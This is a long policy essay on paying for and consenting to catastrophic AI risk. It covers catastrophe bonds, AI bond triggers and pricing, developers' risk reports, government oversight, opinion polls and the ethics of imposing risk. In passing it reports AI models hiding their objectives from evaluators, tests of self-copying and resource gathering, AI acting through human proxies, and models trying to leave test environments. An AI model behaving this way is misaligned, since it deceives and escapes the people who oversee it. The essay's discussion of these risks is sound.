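After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank wanted money to reach poor countries sooner the next time. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps. Donors paid the premiums.

When Ebola returned, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the bonds paid nothing. About 1,700 people had died by July 2019, but the trigger also required 20 deaths in a second country, and neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *The devil's in the detail*). A separate cash fund did send money.

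The trigger for COVID-19 was slow by design. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), it required at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases. China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019. An independent firm confirmed on 17 April 2020, more than 15 weeks later, that all the conditions had been met. The bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries ten days after that, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

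The payout was less than half of the $425 million total. Artemis, a trade publication, explains that a coronavirus outbreak could trigger payment of all $150 million in one class of bonds and swaps, but only a sixth of the $275 million in the other.

Delay matters because the cost of fighting an epidemic grows fast. In 2014 the monthly cost of the Ebola response rose about a hundredfold in four months, from $5 million to $490 million. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake". That is a little harsh for COVID-19. When the bonds paid, the world's poorest countries had recorded only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the global total, though they were doing little testing. The payout was nearly twice the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. But it came to only about $3 million per country, and the bank did not renew the bonds.

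Jamaica's previous bond, for $150 million, had a much simpler trigger but still did not pay out after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024. The hurricane did damage worth about 1.1% of Jamaica's annual output, according to Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, and came close to triggering a $45 million payout. A risk expert told Fortune that the air pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones" (*Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). The investors kept all their money, though other parts of Jamaica's disaster insurance did pay.

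Hurricane Melissa (October 2025) was much stronger. Nine days after it reached land, the calculation agent confirmed that the storm's pressure and path qualified for the full $150 million, and the World Bank (2025) announced the payout. Jamaica had the money by December, according to the actuary Xuan You in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*. Few lawsuits over a disaster end in less than two months. But the World Bank (2025) put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the bond covered 1.7% of it. Caribbean Today's *IDB* reports a later estimate of $12.2 billion, which includes wider economic losses and lowers the share to 1.2%.

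Basis risk is the mismatch between a bond's payout and the sponsor's actual loss. Jamaica could have reduced it by choosing a higher pressure threshold, but then the bond would have paid out more often and investors would have charged more.

Investors who had just lost $150 million wanted more of Jamaica's new bond than was on offer, which allowed Jamaica to increase its size (World Bank, 2026). This gives some hope that an AI bond market could survive its first payout. But hurricane investors already knew that a storm like Melissa was possible, whereas a first AI catastrophe might convince investors in AI bonds that they had misjudged the whole risk.

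### What $50 million a year would buy

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds against extreme AI accidents. They imagine five developers that each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want four to six times that on top because the risk is new and hard to model:

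coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Dividing the premiums by the coupon gives the amount of cover:

$50 million / 14% = $357 million

$50 million / 10% = $500 million

Reti and Weil round this to between $350 million and $500 million. That is at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss and 0.05% of the trillion-dollar accident in earlier sections. They call this range a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Covering $100 billion would take more than twice the money in the world's entire catastrophe bond market, which Fortune put at $47 billion in 2024.

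The cover would also be expensive. The coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, compared with 2.7 times for Jamaica. A developer that paid $10 million a year for $100 million of cover would have paid the full $100 million after ten years. Anthropic, with roughly $130 billion on hand, could set $100 million aside instead. Victims would benefit from the bond because the developer's other creditors couldn't touch the collateral in a bankruptcy. But an extra $500 million would raise what victims recover after the trillion-dollar accident only from 13% to 13.05%.

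These estimates depend heavily on the 2%. If investors believed the chance of losing everything was 0.1% a year, the same formula would give a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%, and $50 million would support between $7 billion and $10 billion of cover. Investors probably wouldn't accept a coupon that low for a risk that nobody can measure.

Reti and Weil care at least as much about preventing accidents as about paying for them. Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. The index would work like a credit rating and could draw on the work of evaluators such as METR.

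Suppose a careful developer pays 10% and a careless one 14%, each for $100 million of cover. The careless one could save $4 million a year by improving, which is far too little to justify the $100 million safeguard from earlier sections. But buying that safeguard already saves the developer $65 million a year in liability, so the index has to supply only the other $35 million. At a difference of four percentage points, that would take $875 million of cover per developer, or about $4.4 billion for all five. This is within the range Reti and Weil hope for, but it assumes that a single safeguard could move a developer from the worst price to the best.

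AI risk bonds, a different design, are meant for the failures of present-day systems, such as confident false answers that do harm. Each developer would write its own trigger, accredited auditors would rate its system, and investors would decide what return they wanted. If the trigger occurred, victims would get the collateral directly, not through the developer.

The theory behind this is that investors compare the bond with a safe investment. Let *r* be what a dollar in the safe investment grows to in a year, *R* what a dollar in the bond grows to if nothing goes wrong, and *p* the probability that investors lose everything. If they care only about averages, they will buy the bond when

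(1 − *p*) × *R* = *r*

If the safe return is 4%, the bond has to pay about 6.1% when *p* is 2% and about 9.5% when *p* is 5%. Real investors dislike risk and would want more, but a developer can still borrow more cheaply by making its system safer.

A developer could also lower *p* by writing a trigger that almost never occurs. Investors would have no reason to object, because they lose money whenever the bond pays victims. Auditors or a regulator would therefore have to reject triggers that are too narrow. Paying victims directly is a good idea whoever writes the trigger.

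### Choosing a trigger

The owner of the cold-storage warehouse would want a bond to pay $50 million for the spoiled medicine quickly. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger, but none would ensure both that amount and quick payment.

A bond with a court trigger pays when a court awards damages. The payout matches the loss closely, but the warehouse might wait years for it, and investors couldn't get their money back while the case was open.

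A parametric trigger depends on a measurement, like the air pressure in Jamaica's bond, so the money could arrive within weeks. For AI, it is hard to find a suitable measurement. Suppose a bond pays out if a leading model is offline for 24 hours. The warehouse would get nothing, because the freight company's agent was working normally when it turned off the cooling, and nor would the victims of a criminal who used a working model to make a pathogen. An outage on a quiet Sunday might trigger the full payout when hardly anyone had lost anything. The developer can also influence the measurement, which no government can do with a hurricane. A developer whose model had been offline for 23 hours would have a reason to wait another hour before restoring it.

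Reti and Weil's example is an AI that gains access to resources above a certain amount. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers asks what would happen if the money were in the name of a human who did whatever the AI wanted. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, nobody has yet issued an AI catastrophe bond because there is no accepted measurement.

An index trigger is met when total losses from AI across the industry reach a set amount, such as $5 billion in a year. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but someone still has to decide which losses AI caused. The warehouse would get nothing in a year with few other large accidents. Careful developers would also share the cost of careless ones' failures, which weakens everyone's incentive to be careful.

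Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measured failure would lock the money away and a court would later decide who should receive it. This would stop the money from disappearing, but victims would still have to wait for the court's decision.

It might be better for the potential victims to sponsor the bonds, as Jamaica does. Kenya could sponsor a bond that paid out if its mobile payment systems failed for three days, whatever the cause. Nobody would need to prove that an AI model was involved or sue a developer in California. But Kenya would be paying for a risk that others had created. At Jamaica's price, $200 million of cover would cost Kenya $13.5 million a year. Donors paid for the pandemic bonds and for Jamaica's first bond in 2021, and a law could make developers pay for bonds like this one.

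Kenya would currently need an intermediary such as the World Bank. Bermuda has about 85% of the world's capacity for such deals, and its rules let the usual vehicles sell cover only to insurers and a few other approved buyers. In January 2026 its regulator proposed a new type of vehicle that could deal directly with governments and large companies, as You reports.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

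Investors in hurricane bonds can study more than a century of storms, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and the closest comparison is with cyberattacks. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance, according to Trout and colleagues. From January to early September 2026, nobody issued a new cyber bond in the form usually sold to large investors, though Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributes this to wider conditions in the insurance market. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reports that the investment manager Man Group expects the existing bonds to cope with models that find software flaws. If an attack doesn't trigger the bonds, investors keep their money, but the bonds haven't paid for any of the damage.

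Carpenter proposes that insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as they already do for terrorist attacks, to make up for the missing record. In the US Treasury's 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. All but the smallest insurers have to estimate the losses. Modelled losses from one attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year on the whole terrorism insurance programme, so an AI version could be cheap.

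Carpenter points out that insurers already know a lot about the damage an AI disaster might do, because a pandemic or a cyberattack costs much the same whether or not AI was involved. This is a good argument, but it concerns only the size of the loss. Bond investors also need to know whether to expect such a disaster once in 50 years or once in 1,000, and the Treasury's exercise doesn't address how likely the attack is.

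*Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), goes further by proposing that one team write detailed stories of disasters and a separate team of underwriters assign each story a probability and a cost. The paper stresses that the teams should be independent, which seems wise, since people who have spent months on a frightening story may find it too convincing.

Suppose the writers describe a cyberattack that costs $20 billion and a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, and the underwriters give them yearly probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. The expected yearly losses are then $200 million for the cyberattack and $1 billion for the pandemic, or $1.2 billion in total. An analyst who looked only at past AI disasters would have put the total at zero. But if the underwriters' probability for the pandemic is ten times too high, the total should be $300 million, and if it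 is ten times too low, $10.2 billion. The method is useful because it makes investors consider disasters they would otherwise have ignored, but they would still be guessing at the price.

Developers also know more about their models than investors do. If investors charge every developer 10%, a dangerous developer with a 5% chance of triggering the bond pays twice its expected loss, while a careful one with a 0.5% chance pays twenty times its own. Careful developers would do better without a bond, and once they left, investors would raise the price again for the dangerous ones that remained. Reti and Weil would require developers that issue bonds to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits. They also suggest that governments could make the cover compulsory, which would keep careful developers in the market. Trout and colleagues reply that somebody would still have to do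 the expensive work of assessing each developer, so bonds can't replace underwriting and audits.

Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. They may be right, but investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the trigger, or because they could get a similar return from hurricane bonds, whose risk they know how to model.

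Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because a storm in Jamaica doesn't cause a stock market crash, but an AI catastrophe might well cause one. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release. Suppose a pension fund has $100 million in shares and $10 million in an AI bond. If a disaster wipes out the bond and cuts the value of the shares by 20%, the fund loses $30 million at once. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, as Reti and Weil suggest, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost. At a 20% coupon, premiums of $50 million would support only $250 million of cover.

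### Pools, funds and bonds compared

The figures below come from the American nuclear pool and vaccine injury fund, the World Bank's bonds, and the AI proposals.

| | Nuclear-style pool | Vaccine-style injury fund | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who funds it** | Operators, mostly after an accident | Manufacturers or developers, through a levy in advance | Investors, in return for premiums from a sponsor or donor |
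| **Who gets the money** | People and businesses with a claim against the operator | People with a listed or proven injury | The sponsor, or victims directly if the contract says so |
| **Capacity** | About $16 billion per nuclear accident; perhaps hundreds of billions for AI if the largest developers stood behind one another | About $4.6 billion in the vaccine fund; $1 billion a year for AI at 83 cents per user | $350–500 million for AI at first, perhaps $3–5 billion later |
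| **Speed** | Days for small claims at Three Mile Island; years for the largest | Two to three years on average | Nine days to confirm Jamaica's payout; more than 15 weeks for the pandemic bonds |
| **Effect on safety** | Potentially strong, if members inspect one another and careless ones pay more | Weak with a flat levy; better if the fund can sue careless companies | Weak at the size first proposed; stronger with several billion dollars of cover and a good index |
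| **People abroad** | Only if the law accepts their claims | Yes, if the fund covers them, as COVAX's did | Yes, if the contract names them, as the pandemic bonds did |
| **Future people** | Only while the pool and its members last | Only if governments leave the savings alone | Almost none, since the bonds last only a few years |

No scheme does well in every row, and none would do much for someone born in 2126. But they would mostly pay for different losses, so a government could use more than one. An injury fund could compensate a patient after a hospital's AI system approved the wrong dose. If a large accident injured thousands of people, a pool of developers could pay for what the fund couldn't. At their likely size, bonds would add little to the pool's capacity, but a country that can't make American developers join a pool could still use them to buy some protection. The developers'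 pool seems the most promising for catastrophes because it is the only one that could raise close to $100 billion.

### Why money can't compensate for extinction

Compensation for a death can help the family, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Another reader commented on AI Frontiers that there would be "no courts, no measurement, no industry". If humanity survived but permanently lost its freedom, there would still be people to compensate, but those in control could refuse to pay.

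The risk of extinction wouldn't affect the price of a bond either. If a bond's terms covered both a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone, an investor who cares only about money would charge for the smaller disaster but not for extinction, because he would be dead whether or not he had bought the bond. If the chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 1%, he would still accept the same coupon.

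Reti and Weil expect that charging safer developers less for cover will also make extinction less likely. That is plausible for precautions that prevent both small and large accidents, such as better monitoring of models that try to leave a test environment. Investors would not give a discount for a precaution that helped only against extinction unless the people running the index chose to reward it.

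A government could instead charge for the risk of extinction before a release. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, the fee for the 8,000 expected deaths in Häggström's example would be $80 billion for a single release, more than half of what Anthropic has on hand. Such a fee might lead a developer to wait until its model was safer, and the government could spend the money on safety research. It would have to spend the money before any extinction, because nobody would be alive afterwards to claim compensation.

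## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and who has been asked?

Each developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, under a safety policy it wrote itself. As of early December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. Governments have sometimes intervened forcefully, but none charges developers for the risk of extinction. The people exposed to the risk have received warnings at most, and hardly anyone has asked them whether they accept it.

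### How a developer arrives at "low"

Anthropic published the first of these safety policies in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would pause until it had certain safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. The old policy already had an escape clause for that situation, though many readers seem to have overlooked it.

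Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers a few catastrophic dangers, describes the models' abilities and the company's safeguards, and rates the remaining risk in words. February's *Risk Report* (2026) rated three of four dangers "very low", in two cases adding "but not negligible". It rated the fourth, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

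Anthropic does not quantify either side of this test. It counts benefits that come from staying among the leading companies, including safety methods that others can copy, advice to governments, and discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits. Some of these help outsiders, but the test does not depend on who bears the risk, so the result would be the same whether the possible victims were Anthropic's customers or people who had never heard of it.

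The company also distinguishes absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices, from marginal risk, which Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. In an invented example, suppose criminals could get the same help from any of five companies' models, and this help creates a 1% chance of a pandemic each year. If one company withdrew its model, criminals would use the other four, and the chance would stay close to 1%. All five companies could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the public faced a 1% chance of a pandemic each year.

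If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. Williams and Freund suggest that the board should also have to approve releases of the most capable models.

The August report gives some idea of the uncertainty behind these ratings. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divided a catastrophe with a new biological or chemical weapon into three steps. Each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make one, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and there is then a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the group uses the weapon or lets it escape. For one group, that gives:

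highest estimate = 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

lowest estimate = 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000

With ten such groups, the chance would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz quotes. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and he thinks even the top is too low. Anthropic expects such an event to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. A 1 in 50 chance per decade of an event that damaging is hard to call low, even though Anthropic's models would account for only part of the danger.

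Outside reviewers have criticized Anthropic's arguments more than its risk ratings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after that review. The next day, it announced in an amended share filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the February version of the policy, reaching this threshold commits the company to pursue certain safety goals, but not to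 stop releasing models.

A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary and lists five versions of it between February and July, though some changes were minor. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release.

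Reviewers also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", and it has already had to correct one of its risk ratings. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons in February, its filters had been missing from contractors' conversations since the previous May.

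Developers sometimes hold a model back. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model called Model 2, and OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Safety may not be Anthropic's only reason, since Model 2 could be too specialised to sell.

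### What Europe requires developers to explain

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, a developer must define in advance which risks it would accept, in measurable terms where possible and with a safety margin. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable by that standard.

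The developer must then send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risk is acceptable, what could make that reasoning fail, and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's risk reports broadly contain the information the code calls for. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models, and to order a model off the market.

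The code improves on a policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes, but the developer still chooses the standard for acceptable risk, and the code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe. Developers must disclose whether outsiders had a say in the decision, but they don't have to give them one.

### Washington's unofficial veto

The American government has more power over model releases in practice than on paper. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but it expressly imposes no licensing requirement. The Commerce Department's export-control order that month nevertheless led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

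An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has watched a rival lose its best products overnight has good reason to treat a request as an order. But licensing systems normally have published criteria, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't tell how much risk the government will accept, or whether it counts risks to people abroad.

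Two proposals in Congress would make the government's power official. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would also make developers liable to third parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Anthropic released two leading models within ten weeks in autumn 2026. At that rate, it would release about eight more before the measures took effect.

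Either bill would give the decision to officials who answer, at least indirectly, to American voters, but a Kenyan, for example, would still have no vote. Even friendly governments depend on invitations from developers to test models before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that for the first time, Britain's AI Security Institute did not take part in testing an Anthropic model before its release. The institute did test that model's successor in advance.

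### What investors and users agreed to

Investors have had the fullest warning. In the October filing for its share sale, Anthropic told them that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they are safe.

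Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

Anthropic's rating of "low" covers the models it has now, while Amodei's estimate covers whatever the whole industry eventually builds, so the two don't conflict. A company could therefore judge every release acceptable without anyone deciding whether the eventual risk is acceptable.

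Investors who dislike the risk can decline to buy the shares, but that won't protect them from the catastrophe. Chakravorti, who leads the global business school at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that Anthropic owes everyone else a "Public Risk Statement" covering how its products could harm them. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks whose harms fell on people mostly "without consent or return". His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content.

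Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures about public benefit describe its efforts, not the results. A franker statement could also cost the company money. Anthropic warns investors that plaintiffs may use its public statements about AI risk as evidence against it. A law requiring every developer to publish such a statement would at least keep the most candid company from being the only one at a disadvantage.

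Users have accepted terms of service, but these mostly cover issues like payment and wrong answers. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users responsible for relying on what ChatGPT tells them. Few people read such terms closely. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a made-up social network, 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are also only about one in seven people worldwide.

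Anthropic surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. The answers are useful for designing a product, but the survey did not cover what risk users would accept in return, and it excluded everyone who doesn't use Claude.

### Objections from inside the companies

Employees know more about unreleased models than almost anyone else, and some have objected publicly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher, Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Coxon had joined that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors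 were moving, according to the news site The State of AI.

Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as another refusal to slow down alone. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

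On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

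It is hard to know how much weight to give these objections, because "many" is imprecise and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join a company like Anthropic. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to favour releases, which makes their objections more credible. The objections that Axios reported show that some of a company's own experts may disagree when it judges a risk acceptable. They concern unreleased models, so they don't show that the models already on sale are too dangerous.

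### What the public says when someone asks

Pollsters have asked the public about AI safety more often than developers or governments have. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, or put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose speed.

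In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% would ban AI smarter than humans. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest on AI regulation.

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries that spring. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. In Kenya, 12% had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans.

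Gallup's question is the most informative of these because it included a downside. Almost anyone would like a product to be proven safe, but YouGov's respondents might have answered differently if that had meant a two-year wait for a new cancer drug. Answers to a vague question like Pew's show people's mood more than what they want anyone to do. The results are reasonably consistent, though, and Gallup's 71-point gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

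A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 came closer to asking about residual risk. In it, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so the survey's wording deserves some caution. The question was also about future AI, not the models people could already use.

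None of these pollsters gave people an estimate of the risk from a particular model and asked whether they would accept that risk, and nobody could have given them a reliable estimate. A good poll can show that most people in a country want stricter rules, which is strong evidence against the claim that the public is happy to leave the decision to developers. But it can't show what people would think after a week of studying the evidence. Whether a majority can consent for the minority is a separate problem.

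Citizens' assemblies try to fix the lack of information by giving randomly chosen people time, expert briefings and a chance to argue. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents to make recommendations on AI in the European Union. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with OpenAI to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them, though this was an online exercise rather than a full assembly. Neither group had the power to approve or stop a release, and no assembly appears to have considered whether the remaining risk of a particular frontier model was acceptable.

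No public ballot appears to have been held on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The closest were the local votes on data centres in the United States on 3 November 2026, when CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, but opponents had campaigned mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Someone who feared an engineered pandemic could have voted against a data centre for that reason, but the result wouldn't have shown why they did. Companies could also still have trained and released their models elsewhere.

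## Is it wrong to impose this risk on people who did not agree to it?

Hardly anyone outside the companies has had a chance to accept or refuse the risk of a particular model. Some critics conclude that releasing the model wrongs the people it endangers, even if no disaster follows. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody may expose another person to a serious risk without that person's consent.
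2. Releasing a frontier model exposes people all over the world to a serious risk.
3. Most of these people have not consented.
4. So releasing the model wrongs them.

Few people would claim that the world's population has actually consented, though some think another kind of consent could take its place. Developers would dispute that the risk is serious, since they rate it "low". Philosophers have argued mostly about step 1, starting long before frontier models existed.

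### A gun that doesn't go off

Suppose a man creeps into a sleeping stranger's bedroom, puts a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet to her head, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, he leaves, and she never finds out. He hasn't harmed her, but almost everyone thinks he has wronged her. Philosophers call this a pure risk, and much of their discussion goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1986). Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, points out that the victim or a bystander could justifiably have used extreme force to stop the man, and that it might be right to punish him severely. A natural explanation is that we have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

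If that is correct, developers can't defend their past releases by pointing out that none caused a catastrophe. Häggström compares these developers with the physicists who built the first atomic bomb. Some of the physicists worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, and the test went ahead in July 1945. In their report the following year, the three still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, but the people in charge of the test didn't. In 2023 OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed more research, and released it.

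MacLean sees consent as the most promising justification for imposing a risk. He doubts that appeals to rights, justice or efficiency will help much in deciding how safe is safe enough. On this view, releasing an AI system without consent is not automatically wrong, but the developer owes everyone a justification and cannot use the most promising one.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a version of this argument from international law. It treats the right to life as the starting point for assessing AI's threat to human survival, and argues that states have an obligation to regulate the technology. That obligation would give a woman in Kenya a reason to demand protection from governments, but not the power to stop a release.

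### Nobody asked, and perhaps nobody could answer

In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, Green (2023) observes that patients sign a consent form before an operation, but bystanders aren't asked to consent to the risk of being hit by a self-driving car. Häggström finds it plausible "at first glance" that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would act immorally by risking Häggström's life without his informed consent, but on reflection thinks that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects that affect everyone. He asks instead for democratic consent, partly because of the risk of extinction. He also expects the companies' plans to upend the labour market and transform society even if they succeed, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without their agreement.

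Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further, arguing that people couldn't validly consent even if someone asked them:

1. Consent counts only if people understand what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can fully explain or predict what a superintelligent system will do.
3. So nobody can validly consent to its release, which amounts to an unethical experiment on human beings.

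Yampolskiy defends the middle step in two papers. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that a complete explanation of a decision would be the whole model, which is too large for anyone to grasp, while a shorter explanation leaves something out. *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* offers a proof that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals.

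These results don't quite support Yampolskiy's conclusion. I can't predict a chess computer's moves, but I can predict that it will beat me, and a person deciding whether to accept a risk cares mostly about the outcome. Patients consent to general anaesthetics, though scientists still don't fully understand how these work, because doctors know roughly how often they go wrong. People would similarly need to know the range of possible outcomes from an AI model and roughly how likely each is. For frontier models, that information is also poor, but better testing could improve it. If Yampolskiy were right, consent could not justify releasing a superintelligent system even if everyone in the world were well informed and agreed to it, which seems too strong.

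Yampolskiy also makes a more practical argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Makers of cars and drugs have to show that their products are safe, he says, but AI developers can release what they like, leaving critics to explain how it could kill everyone. Häggström, too, thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. This demand still holds even if individual consent turns out to be the wrong standard.

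### If everyone had a veto

The usual objection to step 1 is that it would forbid almost everything, as in Hansson's example of drivers and coal fires. Thomson imagines turning on her stove and causing her neighbour's death through a freak accident. If she needed the neighbour's consent to take that risk, the neighbour could stop her from cooking, and anyone under a flight path could ground an airliner by refusing.

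Häggström adds that such vetoes would halt the technological progress that made people richer. But he also reports Hansson's view that it is misleading to speak of informed consent without a veto, because the lack of one "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) calls the veto objection the Paralysis Problem and argues that it defeats a right against risk unless someone can say how large a risk must be to matter morally.

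Some people ask who gave AI companies the right to release language models to an unsuspecting world. In *Should GPT exist?*, a 2023 post, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, replies that one could ask the same about the printing press, electric power and cars. The comparison shows that requiring everyone's consent would be new, but not that it would be wrong. Cars have killed tens of millions of people, and it might have been better to ask some questions about them earlier. The comparison also has limits, since no printing press could have killed everyone.

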